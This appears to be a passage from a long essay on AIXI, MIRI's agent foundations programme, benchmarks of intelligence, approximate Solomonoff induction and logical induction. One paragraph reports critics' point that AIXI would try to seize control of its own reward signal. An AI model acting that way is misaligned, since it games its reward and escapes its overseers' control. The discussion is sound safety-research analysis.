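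AIXI needs a hypercomputer. Yudkowsky (2015) describes it as requiring a high-level halting oracle. Leike and Hutter's results show more precisely that a level-2 oracle is enough to run AIXI exactly, and that an ordinary halting oracle is enough to come within any fixed margin of the best action. For some universal machines, no finite computer can come that close. AIXItl needs only a finite computer, but the computer would have to be impossibly large for AIXItl to consider programs of any useful length.

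AIXI doesn't strictly pass the test of writing a program for an enormous computer, although AIXItl does. The difference matters because assuming a hypercomputer can lead to contradictions. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and each can perfectly predict the other's choice before making its own. If one always matches the other and the other always picks the opposite, no pair of choices satisfies both. Some researchers who use unbounded analysis have answered this objection by accepting only methods that are the limit of feasible ones. This is close to requiring limit computability, which AIXI meets if it is allowed to choose actions slightly worse than the best.

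Moving from a hypercomputer to a finite computer can also count as progress. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, asked experts to review three MIRI papers. One reviewer objected that an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements worked through all possible proofs and so took exponential time. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the existing ideals of induction were uncomputable, and that compared with them, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable".

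### Infeasible solutions that miss the problem

*Unbounded analysis* admits that an infeasible solution can leave out what made the problem confusing. Its example is an agent that can build a successor and should do so only if the successor will pursue the same goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the tiling agents problem in 2013, because each agent should produce another of the same kind, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

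An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate its successor exactly and check everything it would do, but only if the agent were larger than the successor, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent would gain no intelligence by building a successor if it already knew everything the successor would do. To avoid this, Yudkowsky adds the requirement that the agent approve the successor by reasoning about its design in general, without working out each of its actions.

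This version is difficult even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. Before building the successor, the agent must prove that any action these axioms prove safe really is safe. Löb's theorem of 1955 shows that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent would therefore have to prove the safety of the successor's actions one by one, as in the simulation. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with every generation. Researchers at MIRI call this the Löbian obstacle.

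The infeasible model may also have introduced a difficulty that real agents would never face. One of the 2016 reviewers expected no serious problem for an agent that judged its own reliability by probabilities and experience, as people do. Soares largely agreed and said MIRI wanted to turn this intuition into a formal theory. *Unbounded analysis* also allows that the use of logic may cause the obstacle, but asks anyone who thinks so to show how probabilistic reasoning would avoid it.

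A theorist can also hide the confusing part of a problem in a residual term, a quantity that has a symbol but no definition. For example, AIXI's formula assumes that nothing in the environment can damage or alter the agent. One could try to fix this by adding a term for the expected value of all changes to the agent, including the damage if it drops an anvil on its own head. But no computer could evaluate the new formula until somebody defined how to calculate that term.

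Yudkowsky gives a similar example from chess. A philosopher writes that the best move is the one with the greatest "ideal goodness", and a programmer tries to implement this. She writes code to display the board and uses random numbers as a placeholder for goodness. When she gets to the part that should calculate goodness, she has no idea what to write. She could have found this out much sooner by trying to sketch the program on a whiteboard. Yudkowsky warns that a paper that was very easy to write may contain either mistake.

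### Whether the infeasible program has to come first

A program that runs on a laptop would also run on a larger computer, so the first step of Yudkowsky's argument is almost trivially true, but only if the problem stays the same. People often need a solution only for some cases, and those may be feasible even if the general problem is impossible. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it stops, but in 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a tool that could prove that many routines in real device drivers stop. This weakens an argument Soares used against the 2016 reviewers, that heuristics are unlikely to work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work.

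The claim that we are confused about a problem if we can't write a program to solve it, even with unlimited computation, also has exceptions. No program can solve the halting problem, but the problem itself is clear. Allowing hypercomputers would get around this exception, but it would make the test much easier to pass, since one can imagine an oracle for any precisely stated question.

Failing to write the program may also show only that we can't define something we can recognise. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, writing a rule that picks out pictures of cats is implausibly difficult, but a system can learn to do it from examples. Soares could reply that labelled examples provide a score, so brute force could solve this problem too. That seems right, but the hard part is then finding somebody who can score the answers, and we don't need to write a program before doing that.

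Even if both of these claims were true without exception, it wouldn't follow that we should look for the infeasible program first. Anyone who finds a feasible program also has a solution for an enormous computer, because the same program would run on it. So we can't infer from the first claim which program people will find first. In 1912, nearly four decades before Shannon's paper, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built an electrical machine that could checkmate a lone king with a king and a rook. It followed fixed rules based on where the pieces stood, without searching a tree of possible moves. Although it could play only that ending, it did more than Poe had thought possible.

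A brute-force solution can also be a poor guide to finding a feasible one. Brute force could alphabetize 20 names by trying the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders until one is right. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 69 comparisons. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, which shortens Shannon's search, merge sort is not a faster way of searching through the possible orders.

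Soares and Fallenstein argue that theory should come before application where mistakes could kill people, though they accept that "in many cases, application has preceded theory". To show why testing is not enough, they describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), in which an evolutionary program had to design a circuit to produce a regular oscillation. One of its designs worked as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this design.

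This risk is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but it doesn't show that the missing theory has to be about unlimited computation. If anything, the example seems to count against idealised models, since the circuit depended on physical details that such a model would leave out. An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced systems existed, and thought that even a primitive prototype would help a great deal.

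Jacob Cannell objected in a comment on *MIRI's Approach* that imagining unlimited computing power could send researchers in the wrong direction. In his example, someone imagining unlimited power might think about how to simulate all of an infinite universe, but a practical program would compute only what somebody was looking at, as some video games do. Soares replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because you don't have to use it. Another commenter answered that the assumption could still direct attention to the wrong kinds of solution.

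Soares also gave a historical example. Expert systems in the 1970s reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, and their builders could have said that the world was too complicated for anything neater. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks, which replaced many of these rules. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

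Soares expected that a programmer from the future could explain how an advanced AI system builds its model of the world. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the answer to be "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Companies built today's leading systems in a way much closer to this second answer, without first solving the problem in principle. This doesn't show that the systems are safe, which was Soares's main concern.

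### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's later assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts about the part of MIRI's research that sought a complete, principled description of reasoning and decision-making. He agreed that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfactory descriptions of this kind, and that it would be dangerous to build advanced AI without a good reason to expect it to behave well. But he thought this research was unlikely to provide such a reason.

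Dewey's main argument was that he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design an AI system or to explain or fix its faults. The closest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He also thought that a feasible approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive, and that researchers might find it very hard to relate the ideal to a neural network. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the programme. Dewey put more hope in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

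He thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build safe AI if there were little other research on the problem. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%. He still wanted funders to support some of the work, because few others were doing it and he might be wrong.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that researchers already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through a tree of actions. He considered the work of Shannon and Turing, and Bayesian probability, better examples of useful theory. He also compared the mistakes he feared to an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws.

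The reply about AIXI concedes a lot, since AIXI is the best-known infeasible solution to a general problem of intelligence. *Unbounded analysis* claims a different benefit for it. Because Hutter had specified AIXI completely, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else. AIXI therefore helped people find a fault in a whole class of designs, even if nobody used it to build anything. Dewey's evidence mainly concerns whether such models help people build or repair actual systems.

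In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a new machine-learning agenda, and promised a major result. This was logical induction, a computable but extremely slow method of assigning probabilities to uncertain mathematical statements. The Open Philanthropy Project gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed this result very favourably.

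By 2022 the programme's leaders had become much less hopeful. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past research on making AI safe had failed. He explained that some of it had produced results, but too slowly given how soon the two expected advanced AI. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI had supported, was more optimistic. She expected theorists to make a lot of progress by assuming that algorithms with certain abilities exist and asking how to use them safely. In 2024 MIRI stopped funding its agent foundations team, and several of its members continued their research independently.

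## Unreachable optima as benchmarks

AIXI could be useful even if nobody ever builds anything from it. Engineers compare real engines with an ideal engine they can't build, and researchers could compare real agents with AIXI in the same way.

The comparison works well for engines. An engine takes in heat at some temperature H and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature C, both measured from absolute zero. The theory that grew out of Sadi Carnot's work of 1824 implies that the engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − C/H of the heat into work. With steam at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 50%. If two engines running between these temperatures achieve 30% and 40%, the second makes better use of its fuel, and no redesign could increase its work from the same heat by more than a quarter at these temperatures. The formula also implies that hotter steam would raise the limit.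 Engineers can therefore rank engines, calculate how far each is from the optimum, and get some guidance on how to improve them.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way of scoring agents. They had collected definitions of intelligence from many fields and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formula, an agent is a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every history:

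Υ(π) = the sum over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν).

The environments ν are the same ones used in AIXI, and K(ν) is again the length of the shortest program for ν. V(π, ν) is the expected total discounted reward of π in ν, scaled so that the highest possible total is 1.

No agent scores higher than AIXI, because the weighted rewards from the separate environments add up to the expected reward in the mixture ξ, which AIXI maximises. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. In the earlier example with two levers, AIXI tried lever B first and averaged 1.3, but where B gave no reward it got only 0.6, and an agent that always pulled A would have got 1.2.

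The measure gives every policy a number, so it ranks all agents. It can also have a natural midpoint. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2 under a suitably symmetric prior. One such prior pairs each environment with an equally weighted copy in which a reward of r becomes 1 − r, so the random agent's scores in the two average 1/2.

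The distance from the optimum, which is the difference between AIXI's score and the agent's, is harder to estimate. Nobody can compute either score. If the agent is a program, one can approximate both from below, because rewards are never negative. But the difference between two rising estimates can rise or fall, so an agent that seems 0.2 short of the optimum after a year of computation may really be 0.01 short, or 0.5.

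Legg and Joel Veness avoided this problem in 2011 by running several agents, including MC-AIXI-CTW, in randomly generated environments with a time limit and averaging their rewards. This gives a usable ordering of the agents without using AIXI's own score. The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare two options without identifying the best possible one, just as we can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest of all.

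Genewein and colleagues make modest use of the Legg–Hutter measure in *From AGI to ASI*. They define both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence by comparison with people. A system is AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent, it should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The Legg–Hutter measure supports the idea that intelligence extends well beyond both levels, up to AIXI, but they say they don't mean it literally, and they estimate no scores.

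They also qualify the use of AIXI as a benchmark. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with another learning algorithm, or give it a trained model's training data before comparing the two. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is sure to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks, so its performance is not an upper limit on any test that someone could actually run.

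Genewein and colleagues say that practical algorithms are hard to derive from AIXI, just as thermodynamics doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. They admit that the theory behind AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. I would not press the comparison, but I think it deserves a closer look than they give it.

An engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures and compare it with the share of the heat that an engine turns into work. Nobody can make a similar comparison for AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues list as an open question how closely a given amount of computation can approximate it.

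They suggest that the theory supports training a very large predictor on diverse data and adding explicit planning, since AIXI also combines a predictor with a planner. But AI companies were already doing both, so here the theory mostly justifies a method that people had found without it.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the universal machine that runs it, which is in effect the choice of programming language. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. If a 100-bit program translates one machine's programs into another's, switching from the first machine to the second lengthens any shortest program by at most 100 bits and raises the limit on Solomonoff's total prediction error by at most a fixed amount.

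For the Legg–Hutter measure, the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose there were only two environments. Agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Y earns 0.5 in both. If the shortest programs for the environments are 8 and 10 bits long on one machine, X scores 0.0037 and Y scores 0.0024. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, X scores 0.0017 and Y still scores 0.0024.

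Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the real measure is far more unstable than this. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no reward from then on. This environment gets 100 times as much weight as ξ itself. The resulting mixture still gives every environment in the class positive weight, so it counts as a universal prior.

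An agent with this prior believes with about 99% probability that any deviation from π leads to zero reward forever. Following π gives it no evidence against this belief, because the punishing environment and ξ make the same predictions until it deviates. It therefore values deviating at no more than about 0.0099, on a scale where full reward forever is worth 1. If π is the policy of doing nothing, AIXI will do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that, however much it could earn by acting.

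This AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when we score it with the original machine. Any computable policy can also come arbitrarily close to the highest score if we choose the machine to suit it. Leike and Hutter also considered Pareto optimality, a weaker standard that a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They found that every policy meets it, because for any policy, some computable environment rewards exactly that policy's behavior.

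A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with two actions and a known lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program and swaps the two actions at step t if bit t is 1. The bits of a random program are coin tosses, so every policy amounts to acting at random, and all policies are equally good.

One can reply that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the second is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and stops working if the agent lives longer. The dogmatic prior also has to put a suspiciously large weight on a single threat. In most programming languages, a program that punishes any departure from doing nothing is about as long as one that rewards it, so neither should dominate.

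But turning this reply into a theorem would require a definition of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010, starting from the idea that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to simulate. He modelled machines simulating one another at random and looked for a stable distribution over them, which would have favoured the natural ones, but he proved that no such distribution exists.

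Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does, so that it eventually discovers its prior was wrong. This helps the agent learn, but it doesn't fix the benchmark, because AIXI has the maximum score by definition and an agent that explores more can't score higher on the same machine. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter later proved, under an assumption about the world, that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually destroy or disable itself, because it has to keep exploring actions that might be fatal.

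Genewein and colleagues suggest choosing the machine, or in practice the training data, to suit the tasks we care about. That seems sensible, but then the benchmark measures success at tasks people have selected, as ordinary benchmarks do. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, but allowed that it might still serve as a gold standard.

### Networks trained on random programs

Prediction is a better case for the benchmark, because changing the machine does less harm. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues made the most direct attempt to approach the ideal predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained neural networks to predict the outputs, using 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols for each network. A network that predicted such data as well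 as possible would have to predict like a Bayesian mixture of the programs, which is a computable version of Solomonoff's method.

The researchers couldn't compare the networks with Solomonoff's predictor, so they used an upper limit on its error. They measured error by log loss, the number of bits needed to encode the data using the predictions. If a 60-bit program generates a sequence, the ideal predictor needs at most 60 bits, because that program alone gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−60). To calculate the limit, the researchers shortened the programs that had generated the data by cutting instructions that cancelled out, then used the lengths of the shortened programs.

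All the networks beat this limit, and larger ones did better. This is an achievement because the limit is calculated from the program, which the networks were never given. But we still don't know how far the networks are from the optimum. If the limit is 60 bits and a network needs 50, the ideal predictor might need 49 or 20. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit loose.

The distance from the optimum could be measured exactly on data from random suffix trees, because context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for that data and is fast. The largest Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Context tree weighting works at any length, but on sequences of 1,024 symbols the Transformers failed badly and the LSTMs got only moderately worse.

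*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews this experiment and related ones. In one, a coin's bias changed at hidden moments, and the networks' total log loss over 256 tosses came within a few hundredths of a bit of the exact optimum. The review divides a network's loss into the randomness of the data, the loss that even the ideal predictor incurs while learning, and the gap between the network and the ideal. Nobody can measure that gap for Solomonoff's predictor, so every exact comparison in these experiments is with an optimum that a computer can calculate.

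Training on random programs also helped the networks with tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing a string, although Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the Transformers' gain in accuracy as small.

Researchers can also test language models without knowing the optimum. For instance, Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed small images to 48.0% of their size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG image format, not counting the size of the model, which was far larger than the data. Another test checks whether a model's predictions are consistent in a way that any Bayesian predictor's must be. If the order of some coin tosses doesn't matter and a Bayesian gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads, then its prediction for the toss after that, averaged over the possible results of the next toss, must also be 70%. Genewein and colleagues report in their review that Fabian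 Falck and others found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models.

### Small average errors and large individual ones

A predictor very close to the ideal is, on average, nearly as good. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) measured closeness by a predictor's expected extra log loss, in bits, over the whole future on data from the ideal mixture. They proved that if this extra loss is η bits, the predictor's total squared error, averaged over all environments by their prior weight, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most about 0.69η.

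A predictor can be almost as good as the ideal one on average over the mixture and still do far worse in a single environment. Suppose that some string has a probability of one in a billion under the mixture, and that we modify the ideal predictor to give both possible bits a probability of 1/2 for ten million steps after that string. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and the string appears with a probability of only one in a billion, so the expected added loss is at most 0.01 bits. Now take an environment that has a weight of about one in a billion, always produces this string, and then continues in a fixed way. The ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 21, while the modified predictor's is at least 5 million.

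Li and Teng proved that there are infinitely many environments in which an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture can go wrong on this scale. They used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked. The spoiled predictor is artificial, and a trained network may well not fail this way. Still, good average performance doesn't rule out such a failure, so someone who depends on a rare environment can't rely on the average.

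If a rare family of tasks matters, one can devote a fixed share of the training data to it. The possible extra error then depends on that share, not on how rare the tasks were before. In the example, the term that measures the damage is η divided by the weight, or 0.01 divided by a billionth, which is ten million. If the family made up 1% of the training data, with the same closeness to the new mixture, the term would be 1.

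Li and Teng's theorem also covers a change of machine, but the guarantee weakens by a factor of up to 4^c, where c is the number of bits needed to translate between the machines. With c = 100, that factor can reach about 10⁶⁰.

### The second best

If we measure closeness to the optimum by expected reward, closer is trivially better. An agent within 0.01 of AIXI, such as the ε-optimal version, loses at most 0.01. But people who try to approximate an ideal usually make their system resemble it in some other respect, for instance by considering more hypotheses or planning further ahead, and a system can resemble the ideal more closely yet perform worse. Sen gives the example of a person who prefers red wine to white but may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

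In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about unreachable optima, the theorem of the second best. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions, and one of them can't be satisfied. The best outcome still possible will then generally violate the other conditions too, so satisfying more of the original conditions isn't necessarily an improvement.

For example, suppose a factory has a monopoly and also pollutes. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 40 worth of damage to the neighbours, and buyers will pay 100 − Q for the last unit when the total is Q. An ideal economy would have competition and would make the factory pay for the damage, but suppose the government can't tax pollution. Competition would drive the price down to 20, so firms would make 80 units. The monopolist maximises its profit by making only 40, which happens to be the best quantity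 once we count the damage. Breaking up the monopoly would therefore satisfy one more condition of the ideal but reduce the total benefit to society, after all costs, from 800 to 0.

Partial improvements can still work under the theorem. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that if the conditions don't interact, failing to satisfy one is no reason to abandon the rest. In the example, the conditions interact because pollution depends on output.

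The parts of an intelligent agent often interact, so making one part more like AIXI's can make the whole agent perform worse. AIXI has an excellent model of its environment and plans as far ahead as its discounting makes worthwhile. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues found in 2015 that planning further ahead can hurt an agent with a poor model. When an agent has to estimate its model from limited data, a longer plan gives it more opportunities to exploit errors in the model, so a shorter horizon can lead to better actions even when rewards far in the future matter.

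Even Carnot's limit is not always worth approaching. An engine that reached it would have to run infinitely slowly and so would deliver no power. In a simple model that Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn published in 1975, an engine delivers the most power at an efficiency of 1 − √(C/H), which is 29% for the temperatures used above. An engineer who wants a powerful engine should therefore aim well below 50%. One response is to choose an optimum that already takes the limits into account, such as the best program an agent's own machine can run.

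### Deeper search and worse moves

Looking further ahead brings a game-playing program closer to Shannon's perfect player, and chess programs generally play better when they do it. But in 1979 Dana Nau proved that there are infinitely many games in which looking further ahead makes a program more likely to choose the wrong move, unless it can search all the way to the end. Don Beal independently found a similar effect.

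A simple model makes the effect easy to see. Every position offers two moves, and a position is won for the player to move if at least one of them leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose that the results at the end of the game are random and independent, in the proportion that makes 38% of the positions at every level lost for the player to move. The program misjudges 10% of the positions where its search stops. It then works backwards in the usual way, and the share of starting positions that it misjudges rises with the depth of the search:

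| Moves looked ahead | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

The increase comes mainly from lost positions. To identify a lost position, the program has to evaluate both of the positions that can follow it correctly, so at a depth of one it fails 19% of the time. It does better on won positions, failing only about 7% of the time, but not by enough to make up for the lost ones. If the program could search to the end of the game, it would make no errors.

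Nau found in 1982 that the effect disappears in a similar game where neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, as they often do in chess. Judea Pearl suggested that chess programs also escape it because many bad moves lose quickly, so a deeper search finds some positions whose value is certain. However, Nau and several colleagues reported in 2010 that looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. Whether searching more like Shannon's player helps therefore depends on what kinds of errors a program makes, which can't be learned from the definition of perfect play.

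### Approximately coherent beliefs

Philosophers face the same problem with ideals of belief. A standard ideal is that a person's degrees of confidence should be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Nobody manages this for all of their beliefs. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asked why people who can't be coherent should try to be less incoherent. Drawing partly on work with Glauber De Bona, she argued that reducing incoherence is worthwhile if it brings more of the benefits that make coherence valuable, and that whether it does depends on how people reduce it.

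Suppose somebody is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. They would regard 60p as a fair price for each of two bets, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1, so they are certain to lose 20p. If they lower both figures to 55%, the certain loss falls to 10p. Their beliefs also become more accurate whether or not it rains. The squared difference between their confidence and the truth, added up over both claims, falls from 0.52 to 0.505.

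Suppose instead that they move to 90% for rain and 20% for no rain. The certain loss is again only 10p, so by that measure they are just as close to coherence. But if it stays dry, their inaccuracy rises from 0.52 to 1.45. Accuracy is guaranteed to improve only if they move straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs, which here are 50% and 50%. So Staffel can accept that some ways of approaching an ideal do harm and still identify ways that don't.

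With two claims, it is easy to tell which adjustments to their probabilities would move them towards coherence. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a list of probabilities for logical formulas is coherent is NP-complete. Someone with hundreds of connected beliefs may therefore have no practical way to find such adjustments.

Jennifer Carr defends ideals of this kind without relying on their usefulness as advice. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), she distinguishes ideal epistemology, which studies pure epistemic rationality and sets human limitations aside, from non-ideal epistemology, which looks for norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. She considers the two compatible because they evaluate beliefs for different purposes. A long proof with a subtle mistake is still a bad proof, even if nobody could fairly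 blame the mathematician for missing it. Similarly, falling short of an ideal can be a real flaw in somebody's beliefs even if they could not have avoided it. The theorem of the second best is no objection, because it concerns what people should do about their flaws.

Carr's defence suits coherence better than it suits AIXI. Coherence is a single standard that rules out the same combinations of beliefs for everybody. AIXI also needs a prior, and under the dogmatic prior its optimal policy is to do nothing. To call an agent flawed for differing from AIXI, we would first need a reason to prefer one universal machine, and so one prior, to another.

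## What unlimited computation leaves out of a model of a mind

A mind with limited resources has some problems that a mind with unlimited computation doesn't have. It needs sensible opinions about calculations it hasn't finished, and it lives in a world that is too big for it to simulate and that contains other minds like it. Using AIXI as a benchmark assumes that AIXI and a real agent face the same problem and differ only in how well they solve it, as Carnot's ideal engine and real engines differ in how well they turn heat into work. If the ideal agent never faces the problems of a limited mind, a real agent's distance from the ideal doesn't measure how well it handles them.

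Unlimited computing power can make some problems disappear, so a theorist who assumes it has no reason to work on them. This is a stronger criticism of AIXI than the complaint that it is too slow, and it holds even though Soares was right that extra computing power can't make a problem harder.

### Logical omniscience

Suppose a bet pays £1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. No computer could compute that digit with any known method, so 10p seems a fair price.

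The laws of probability don't allow someone who hasn't computed a digit of π to give a 10% probability that it is a 7. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from the axioms alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". If the digit is a 7, anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If it is some other digit, they must be certain that it isn't a 7. The only permitted probabilities are therefore 1 and 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives this argument for the 87,653rd digit, and says that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

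Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed it in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted 2012), using a case from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

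A standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose money. If the digit is really a 3, paying 10p for the bet on 7 is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker could plan to profit from this only by knowing the digit. Hacking therefore proposed counting something as possible for a person as long as they don't know it to be false. On this view, 10% is a reasonable probability until somebody works out the digit.

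But a probability of 99% is then just as permissible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that applying the rule about implications only once somebody has proved them doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncertain about which program produced their data, but never about what a given program does, because they can run it for as long as it takes. A computationally limited agent may have two theories and be unable to work out what either predicts.

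### A market that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bookmaker but limited the bookmaker's computing power. They imagined an algorithm that sets prices each day for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

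The traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices, and each has time polynomial in n to choose its orders for day n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible on a given day if it would result from some way of calling statements true or false that fits the list of statements proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market, and an algorithm that meets it is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short summary of the theory, presents this as a standard for reasoners who haven't yet worked out everything that follows from what they know.

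The criterion has many consequences because some trader can profit from a persistent mistake. Suppose a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50. A trader that buys both pays 90 cents for shares that are together worth exactly $1, and it doesn't need to know what the statement means. If such gaps kept appearing, its gains would have no limit. Each price must also settle down eventually, because if it kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could make 20 cents on every swing.

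The market also sets a sensible price for the bet on π. Suppose that on day n it must price the claim that the 10ⁿth digit is a 7. (Traders would have enough time to compute the nth digit.) If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader that bought a share in every such claim at 5 cents would gain 5 cents a day on average. At 15 cents, it could gain as much by selling. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some polynomial-time program can find a pattern in the digits.

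A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it has proofs of them. If a program only outputs numbers in a certain range, the inductor learns to assign a high probability to later outputs falling in that range, even when running the program would take far too long.

Some statements are about the market's own prices, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". It is true if the price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. A logical inductor's price for such statements approaches 50 cents.

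The algorithm they constructed goes through three steps each day:

1. Take the first n programs from a list of all polynomial-time traders, give them budgets they can't overspend, and combine their orders into one large order, with less weight on traders later in the list.
2. Search for prices at which this combined order could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist.
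3. Publish those prices.

The combined order can therefore gain at most $1 over all time. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combination would too, so no trader can.

### Computable but intractable

A computer could carry out every step of this algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that its running time is "abysmal", but they don't give a specific one. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices.

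No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, for much the same reason that the speed prior can't. Suppose one did, and consider again the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents." A trader could calculate the price in advance and know whether the statement was true. It would then make at least 50 cents by buying one share if the statement was true or selling one if it was false. By repeating this with a new statement each time the last one was settled, the trader would exploit the market. The argument holds whether or not P equals NP.

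No program can calculate how long the algorithm will take to become accurate, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement were a theorem. We could then find out whether any statement was a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin that the price falls outside after the calculated day. If the statement has no proof, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search would succeed whenever the first could not. But Church and Turing proved that no program can decide which statements are theorems.

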